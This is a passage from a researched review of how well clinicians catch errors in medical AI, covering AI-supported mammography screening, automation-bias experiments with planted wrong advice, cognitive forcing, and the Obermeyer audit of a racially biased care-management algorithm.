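The second radiologist therefore read about 7% of the scans, which contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Readers could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and readers turned these marks on after first examining the image without them. This resembles cognitive forcing, in which reviewers must record their own judgement before they see a recommendation, although here readers could already see the risk score.

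Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists. A radiologist who knows that cancer is common among scans with a score of 10 will act on weaker signs in those scans, and will want stronger signs before recalling a woman with a score of 3. Acting on weaker signs produces more false alarms, but radiologists will do this mainly in the small group of scans with high scores, where many of the alarms will be real.

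The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the AI's scores. The protocol required them to recall any woman whose score was in the highest 1%, except for obvious false positives. Of the first 490 such women, they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301 (61%). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) argues that these decisions were important in keeping false alarms low.

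In January 2026, *The Lancet* published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The table combines these results with the counts from Hernström and colleagues.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
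| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. Lång and colleagues did not time the work, but assumed a rate of 50 mammograms an hour and estimated from the first 80,000 women that the arrangement had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of reading.

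An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to have a worse prognosis, so their number is an important test of a screening programme. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that halving the human reading of most mammograms did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that AI made them rarer.

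Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Most of its rise came from extra detections, since the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced at the next screening, when they would have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which offers some reassurance about needless treatment. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

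The AI-supported readers passed one of the two tests of success by beating their unaided baseline, which was demanding because it used two radiologists for every scan. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also covered only one programme and one AI product, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience.

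Non-randomised data from large programmes elsewhere show similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at almost the same recall rate. Other changes in staff, equipment or patients could explain part of these differences.

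This record is much better than that of computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that also marked suspicious areas. The breast radiologist Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American clinics adopted it widely, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. Lång and colleagues cite research in which the software increased false positives and the detection of early, non-invasive cancers, but not the detection of invasive ones.

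### How often readers catch the AI's errors

The Swedish trial did not measure how often readers caught the AI's errors. The closest evidence is the six cancers that a radiologist found in women with low AI scores, from 1 to 7. Calculating a catch rate would also require the number of cancers with low scores that the radiologist missed. Some of the six women may also have reported a lump, which was itself a reason for recall.

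In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured these catches directly. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately chosen many mammograms that the AI had misread, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms.

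| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: median share readers found | 71% | 39% |
| False alarms by the AI: median share readers correctly cleared | 21% | 39% |

When the readers used AI, they became much worse at finding the cancers it had missed. This is the same omission error seen in the cockpit experiment, this time among experienced professionals using a real product. But the readers became better at clearing women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked for recall when working alone, compared with only two when using AI. The AI had flagged three areas on that mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

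Another possible explanation is that the readers became less willing to recall anyone, which would explain both the drop in detection and the rise in the share of healthy women they cleared. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so the effect of AI is hard to separate from the effect of seeing the mammograms again.

The eye-tracking data may help explain how the readers missed the cancers. On those cases they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a fall of about 6%. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop from 71% to 39%. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

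AI can also draw radiologists' attention to lesions. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a newer version of the software used in Sweden. They looked longer at the areas that contained lesions when they used the software. They also distinguished cancers from healthy breasts slightly better overall, although their sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly.

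In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Strasbourg had a first reader, either an AI or a radiologist, mark suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women. A second reader, always a radiologist, could then accept, dismiss or add to the marks. The published counts allow estimates of both rates in the review formula. Across 1,760 readings, each of a single breast, the first reader was wrong 446 times, and the second corrected 213 of those errors, a catch rate of 48%. The second reader wrongly changed 68 of the 1,314 correct first readings, or 5%. Overall, review cut the error rate from 25% to 17%.

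Second readers corrected 49% of the first readers' false alarms but found only 38% of the cancers the first readers missed. These rates combine AI and human first readers, and they are approximate because the paper reports that the two readers agreed 86.6% of the time, while its counts work out to 84.0%.

Sossavi and colleagues found no sign that radiologists deferred to the AI more than to a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of correcting it were roughly twice as high if it came from the AI than if it came from a radiologist. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they were told who had done the first reading, and in 13.6% when they were not. The radiologists had good reason to be sceptical of the AI, since it raised many false alarms and they had read a summary of its common failures beforehand. The extra scrutiny helped mainly with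 those false alarms, but it also led second readers to dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly marked in 13 readings. Nobody dismissed a cancer that a human colleague had marked. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%).

### Why the experiments and the trial can both be right

In the Dratsch experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. In Taib's experiment, the AI had missed a cancer in 23% of the mammograms. Neither rate could occur in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. Readers can therefore do much worse on cancers the AI misses while the programme as a whole finds more cancers.

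Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the AI marks 64 of the cancers and misses 16. If the readers' catch rate on those 16 falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in Taib's experiment, they overlook about five more cancers. They make up for this if the AI's marks help them find five more of the other 64, an improvement of only eight percentage points. All the numbers except the two catch rates are invented, but they show how a successful programme could still have a strong automation bias.

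The readers' tasks also differed between the studies. Dratsch's readers received a finished answer for every mammogram, and many had little experience to draw on in challenging it. The Swedish readers received a risk score and, on some scans, marks that they could check against the image. A second radiologist also read the scans most likely to contain cancer, and readers could refer any difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

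Finally, the experiments measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while the trial measured results across all women. A woman whose tumour the AI fails to mark could be worse off in the Swedish arrangement, because one radiologist reads her scan instead of two and knows that the AI gave it a low score. In the trial, invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, were the only major type that radiologists found less often with AI (31 against 40). This is only weak evidence of such harm, because the difference is well within chance and an earlier study cited by Hernström and colleagues did not find lower AI scores for these cancers.

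Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers set their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. The obvious way to miss fewer is to mark more areas, which takes up readers' time. In their experiment, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

Radiologists could instead take time from the low-risk scans. At 50 mammograms an hour, the Swedish radiologists spent about 100 hours reading scans with scores of 1 to 7 for every cancer they found. For scans with a score of 10, two readers together needed about 34 minutes per cancer. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that Iris Chen and colleagues in Los Angeles think radiologists can likely trust low-risk results, because the few cancers their AI missed were usually small. But they were considering annual screening, whereas most Swedish women wait 18 months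 to two years between screenings, which gives a missed tumour longer to grow.

Lång and colleagues had a radiologist read every scan, partly because the law on AI reading scans alone is unsettled. They warned that readers may come to rely on the system too much as they get used to it. In an editorial on Taib's experiment, the radiologist Paola Clauser also warned that software updates could make an AI less accurate without its users noticing. She recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on local mammograms. This would detect a decline in the AI's performance but not in the radiologists'. The hospital would have to test the radiologists separately on cancers that the AI is known to miss.

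## Physicians given wrong advice in two randomised experiments

Outside radiology, two research teams have tested how doctors respond to wrong advice. One used a chatbot that suggested diagnoses for written cases, and the other used software that classified heart sounds. Both teams planted the errors, so they knew when the advice was wrong.

### Written cases with a chatbot's advice

Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could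 use their usual reference sources and choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older model.

The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. A copy of the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

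Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), participants earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against them, choosing the best one and proposing next steps. The researchers also scored the top diagnosis separately.

| | Clean advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
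|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they do not equal the gaps between the raw averages.

These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, its top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. As a catch rate, that would probably overstate how well the physicians scrutinised the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and a physician who never read the advice could not be misled by it.

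Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures how much errors in that advice hurt the physicians' performance. It cannot show whether they would have done better without AI. The abstract of a talk by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", although the trial had no such group.

An earlier trial by Qazi's team did include a comparison group without an LLM. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 Pakistani physicians with AI training worked through up to six cases. Those who could consult an LLM scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after adjustment. Both groups took about the same time per case. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

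Together, the two trials allow a rough estimate of how harmful a wrong recommendation is. Errors in half the cases lowered scores by 14 points on average, or about 28 points per flawed case if the other cases were unaffected. This almost exactly matches the gain from LLM access in the earlier trial, so physicians who received a flawed recommendation may have done about as well as they would have without AI. The estimate is loose because physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% in one trial and 71.4% in the other, which suggests that the cases or the marking differed.

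In a follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce the damage from wrong advice. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings were an average from three LLMs of different families. Part of the gain may therefore have come from having other models check the advice, and the traffic light would not warn of an error that all three models shared.

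### Heart sounds with a failing AI

The physicians in Pakistan had to spot individual errors, but reviewers may also have to notice when a system that used to work has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 more experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified each recording, and the screen showed two graphs of the sound. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96%.

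The researchers had set the AI's recommendations by hand. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the recordings in each block were normal, so by the third block the AI was no better than chance. In the last block, the graphs and the sound also came from different recordings, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong in that block could have scored 100% on it by choosing the opposite answer.

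Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last.

| Recordings | Accuracy of the AI alone | Participants with AI, compared with the AI alone | Participants with AI, compared with the unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | Worse (81.5%) | No loss reported |
| 11–20 | 60% | Better | Worse |
| 21–30 | 50% | Better | Worse |
| 31–40 | 0% | Better (58.3%) | Worse |

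Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's label, which gives an unaided baseline. Accuracy on these first answers did not change significantly across the four blocks, so the later recordings were not noticeably harder, and most of the decline presumably came from the advice.

In the first block, human review lowered accuracy from the AI's 90% to 81.5%. Even if the participants never caught the AI's one error in ten recordings, they must have wrongly overridden at least 9% of its correct recommendations. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so the participants' accuracy of 58% was also the share of errors they caught. That is higher than the 20% to 46% of Dratsch's radiologists, but those radiologists had five categories to choose from. With only two possible answers, someone who ignored the AI and guessed would catch half of its errors.

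Participants failed one of the two tests of success when the AI was good and the other when it was poor. Schlicker and colleagues also use these tests.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such failures, using tools that track changes in how common a condition appears to be. But such a tool could have missed this failure, because the number of recordings the AI labelled abnormal barely changed across the four blocks (six, seven, six and five) while its accuracy fell to zero. A hospital would have had to compare the labels with confirmed diagnoses to detect the problem.

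### Why judging first was expected to help

Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's label, and could then change their answer. The other half saw the label before they heard the recording. Schlicker and colleagues expected the group that judged first to catch more errors. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that people think it through.

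The idea came from attempts to reduce diagnostic errors in medicine. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking, which relies on familiar patterns, from slower analysis. Experienced doctors depend heavily on pattern recognition, which usually serves them well but can lead them to settle on a diagnosis too soon. A checklist, a pause before the final diagnosis or a rule that the doctor must exclude an alternative is meant to prompt slower analysis when it is needed.

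These techniques had mixed results before anyone applied them to AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who were taught about cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. It also describes a study in which training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors.

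O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested an on-screen checklist called SLOW, which prompted doctors and students to consider whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case was. Participants who used it solved an average of 2.8 of ten cases, compared with 3.1 for those who did not. They did not take significantly longer, so some may have clicked through the prompts. About three-quarters of those who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, which left only 76 participants and little chance of detecting a small benefit. Doctors who tried the checklist in separate interviews felt it made them more thoughtful.

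Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice.

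Buçinca and colleagues gave two reasons why choosing first might help. People tend to become anchored to a suggestion they see at the start, and choosing first makes them examine the evidence. People who have already chosen may also be curious about why the AI disagrees with them, and so read its explanation more carefully.

The three forcing designs together significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. But participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. A hospital that introduced such a design could therefore expect complaints, and the staff least inclined to think hard might benefit least.

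### Why judging first did not help with the heart sounds

Across the whole heart-sound experiment, the two groups performed about equally well. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's label first, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. The change in performance across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block alone is less certain. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

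Even if judging first did no harm, it failed to protect these participants. In the last block, the AI disagreed with them only when their first answer was right, so every switch to the AI's answer replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. These switches resemble the strong form of automation bias, which looking at the evidence first cannot prevent, because these participants had already looked.

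Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the initial answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth block. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. Judging first may have made this worse, because someone who has committed to an answer notices every disagreement.

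Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative, and the evidence for it is weak. Between the first and last blocks, participants' confidence in their final answers fell by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.37, both on five-point scales. One drop became statistically significant a block earlier than the other, but it was not necessarily steeper.

The way the AI's accuracy was described may also have mattered. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI that misjudged one type of pattern. People told that the AI was "20% wrong" misclassified 13% of those patterns, compared with 20% for people given the equivalent description "80% correct" and 29% for people given no figure. Telling the heart-sound participants that the AI was wrong 4% of the time might therefore have made them more suspicious, although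 classifying patterns is very different from practising medicine.

The heart-sound AI also gave participants only a one-word label, so those who disagreed could replay the recording but had no reasoning to check for flaws. Buçinca's participants could read why their AI had made its suggestion, and the forcing designs were meant to make them think about those reasons.

Judging first can work well when the AI is accurate. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments. They were right in 96% of the 395 where they accepted the AI's answer and in 32% of the 104 where they rejected it. These clinicians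 would have gained from deferring more often, whereas the heart-sound participants needed to defer less, and reviewers cannot tell which applies to them just by judging first.

The heart-sound experiment has other limits. Every participant heard the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later results, although the steady unaided accuracy makes a large effect less likely. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings, while a real system might deteriorate slowly or fail only for some patients. The mismatched graphs appeared only in the last block, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effect from that of the wrong labels. Most importantly, listening to a recording is only one part of a diagnosis. A doctor on a ward could get independent evidence by examining the patient, checking vital signs and ordering an ultrasound scan of the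 heart, but would also have less time and more distractions.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

An AI can explain its advice instead of giving only a one-word label. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind one diagnosis.

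| Form of advice | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often radiologists' answers matched wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. For the ranked list, it counts answers that matched GPT-4's first choice.

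Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise errors, but their comparison gives little reason to think that the reasoning itself exposed the errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice much less often than those who saw the ranked list, but they resisted it about as well as those who received a bare diagnosis (30% and 31%). The researchers suggest that a list of five named diseases discourages people from considering others.

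Some of the 12.2-point gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. But this restriction also removed the cases where the choice of format could matter most, and the step-by-step format still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

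Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons an LLM gives, however fluent, may not reflect how it reached its answer, which makes them less useful for checking it. They also cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. If that holds more widely, asking doctors to judge first could weaken the effect of good advice as well as bad.

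### Advice during a consultation

A doctor whose answer matches wrong AI advice may have followed it, but a difficult case can also mislead the doctor and the AI in the same way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates these explanations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor could not see them.

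When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. Doctors would probably have made many of the 29 matching errors alone, but without the hidden suggestions for comparison, the researchers might have blamed automation bias for all of them. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, since the adjusted 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points fewer matches with visible suggestions to 37 points more. Because doctors can make the same errors without seeing the advice, the 30% and 31% in Spitzer's experiment may also overstate how often the AI misled radiologists.

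The assistant helped doctors overall. After adjustment, they included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible advice, compared with 62.3% without it. Their first choice was correct more often with advice (57%, up from 47.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Consultations with advice averaged just over six minutes, about 35 seconds longer than those without it.

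The gains came mainly from the hardest cases. In the hardest quarter, visible advice raised accuracy by 44 points, but in the easiest quarter it lowered accuracy by 8. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that unaided doctors in the same study often got wrong. A case that those doctors got wrong by chance would appear to improve with AI. Still, it is plausible that advice does the most harm where a doctor would have done well alone, and a hospital could test this.

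The comparison also favoured the assistant. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases and did not let the doctors use any other diagnostic aids, which they could have consulted in a real surgery. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### When the AI is right and doctors still make errors

Clinicians differ in how readily they follow AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in an earlier study, who relied mainly on their own judgement. Clinicians who are reluctant to follow an AI protect patients from its mistakes, but they also harm patients when they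 reject correct advice.

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) documented this harm in the diagnosis of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Severe cases are often fatal if untreated, and a missed diagnosis can keep a patient from getting a new valve. Five American cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, 100 of which showed severe stenosis according to an expert panel. Each cardiologist read every scan twice, once with and once without software that detects the condition from the scan's measurements.

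The software correctly flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists identified 79.4% of them without the software and 83.8% with it, so they still missed about one in six when shown the correct answer. The improvement was not statistically significant.

Most of the misses were in patients with low-gradient stenosis. Doctors often judge how narrow a valve is by the pressure difference across it, known as the gradient. If the heart pumps little blood, the gradient can look moderate even though the valve is severely narrowed. The cardiologists found 66.4% of these cases alone and 71.7% with the software, compared with 94.0% and 97.4% of the high-gradient cases. They therefore overrode more than a quarter of the software's correct warnings in low-gradient patients, whose gradient seemed to contradict the software.

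The cardiologists had some reason for caution, because about 15% of the software's warnings did not match the experts' diagnosis of severe stenosis. These warnings were for 18 of the 50 patients with moderate stenosis, all of whom had signs of heart damage. The software flagged none of the 50 patients with mild or no stenosis. It did make the cardiologists more consistent about which patients they would refer for further tests, and it cut their average reading time from 6.0 to 4.5 minutes.

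Playford and colleagues, who developed the software, attribute the remaining errors to a lack of trust and to long-standing reporting habits. One cardiologist's performance did not improve with the software, and the overall improvement in accuracy became statistically significant when they excluded that cardiologist. However, they decided on the exclusion after seeing the results, and a hospital that introduced the software would still have doctors who disregarded it.

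## Doctors deciding who gets extra hospital care

In the studies of mammograms and heart scans, each error concerned a single patient, and a doctor could in principle find it by looking closely at that patient. Some errors show up only when someone compares thousands of patients. One of these arose in care-management programmes, which American health systems run to give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most.

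Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment in extra care. It referred patients at or above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information from the patients' medical records and insurance claims and considered whether the patients would benefit. Doctors got no prompt about patients below the 55th percentile, however ill they were.

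### How predicting costs concealed illness

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The prediction was an imperfect guide to need. Sicker people generally cost more, but only if they get treated, and Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

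Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

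Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how many places this affected. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a group of 1,000, 288 places would go to different people. The change was large because places were scarce and many Black patients who narrowly missed the cut-off were sicker than White patients who narrowly made it.

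A better algorithm would probably not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was trying to predict. When the researchers trained their own algorithm to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of the patients at or above its 97th percentile were Black, compared with 14.1% for a similar algorithm trained to predict cost.

### What the doctors' discretion achieved

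Doctors could have corrected some of this by enrolling patients who were sicker than their scores suggested. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those that four simulated rules would have picked to fill the same number of places.

| How patients get a place | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, with doctors' decisions | 19.2% | 3.3% |
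| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random rule enrols as many people at each score as were actually enrolled, but ignores everything else about them. Comparing it with actual enrolment therefore shows what the doctors added to the score. The Black share of enrolment was 0.9 percentage points higher with the doctors' decisions. That is roughly 12 of about 1,300 places, a difference well within chance (*P* = 0.83).

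Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the Black share by 8.6 percentage points, and the doctors' choices raised it by about a tenth as much. The Black share differs by 12 points between choosing by predicted cost alone and choosing by predicted health alone, and the doctors closed 2 points of that gap, or about a sixth. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the first comparison is also consistent with doctors correcting none of it.

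The last column of the table shows that the enrolled patients had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, while patients chosen at random from those with similar scores would have had 3.4%. By this measure, the doctors did no better than chance at giving places to sicker patients, whatever their race.

The number of referrals may be part of the reason. For every 1,000 patients, doctors would have received about 420 referrals, one for each patient between the 55th and 97th percentiles, but only about 13 patients joined the programme. A doctor who gets that many referrals for so few places has little reason to study each one carefully.

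The comparison may also be unfair to the doctors. Enrolment depended partly on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home, and the simulations could not account for all of these. Doctors may have chosen the patients who seemed most likely to benefit, which a count of chronic conditions would not capture. The figures cover who enrolled but not the doctors' reasons or the time they spent, so they cannot be used to calculate how often doctors caught the algorithm's errors.

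### Why it took an audit to find the error

Suppose a doctor reviews 50 referred patients, six of whom are Black. On average, the six have one more chronic condition than White patients with the same scores. Individual patients can easily differ by two or three conditions, so a gap of one between groups of six and 44 could well be chance. The doctor would need far more patients, with their scores and diagnoses side by side, to recognise a pattern.

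No single score would look wrong either, because each was a reasonable forecast of spending. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. A hospital that checked the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would have found little sign of racial bias. To find it, the hospital would have needed an ethics check that asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

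Still, a doctor could have corrected for the bias without knowing about it, just by recognising that a particular patient was very ill. The table shows that choosing the sickest patients at each score would have removed most of the disparity. Seeing one patient at a time therefore better explains why doctors did not discover the fault than why they failed to enrol sicker patients. But they may also have lacked a basis for comparison when choosing whom to enrol, because a doctor can judge that a patient would benefit from extra care, but not whether another doctor's patient needs the place more.

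Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get all of this for a commercial product. Obermeyer's team compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that the Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The comparison also required data on race, which the algorithm excluded. A hospital that deletes race from its records to keep a system fair could no longer run this check.

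The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced predicted cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

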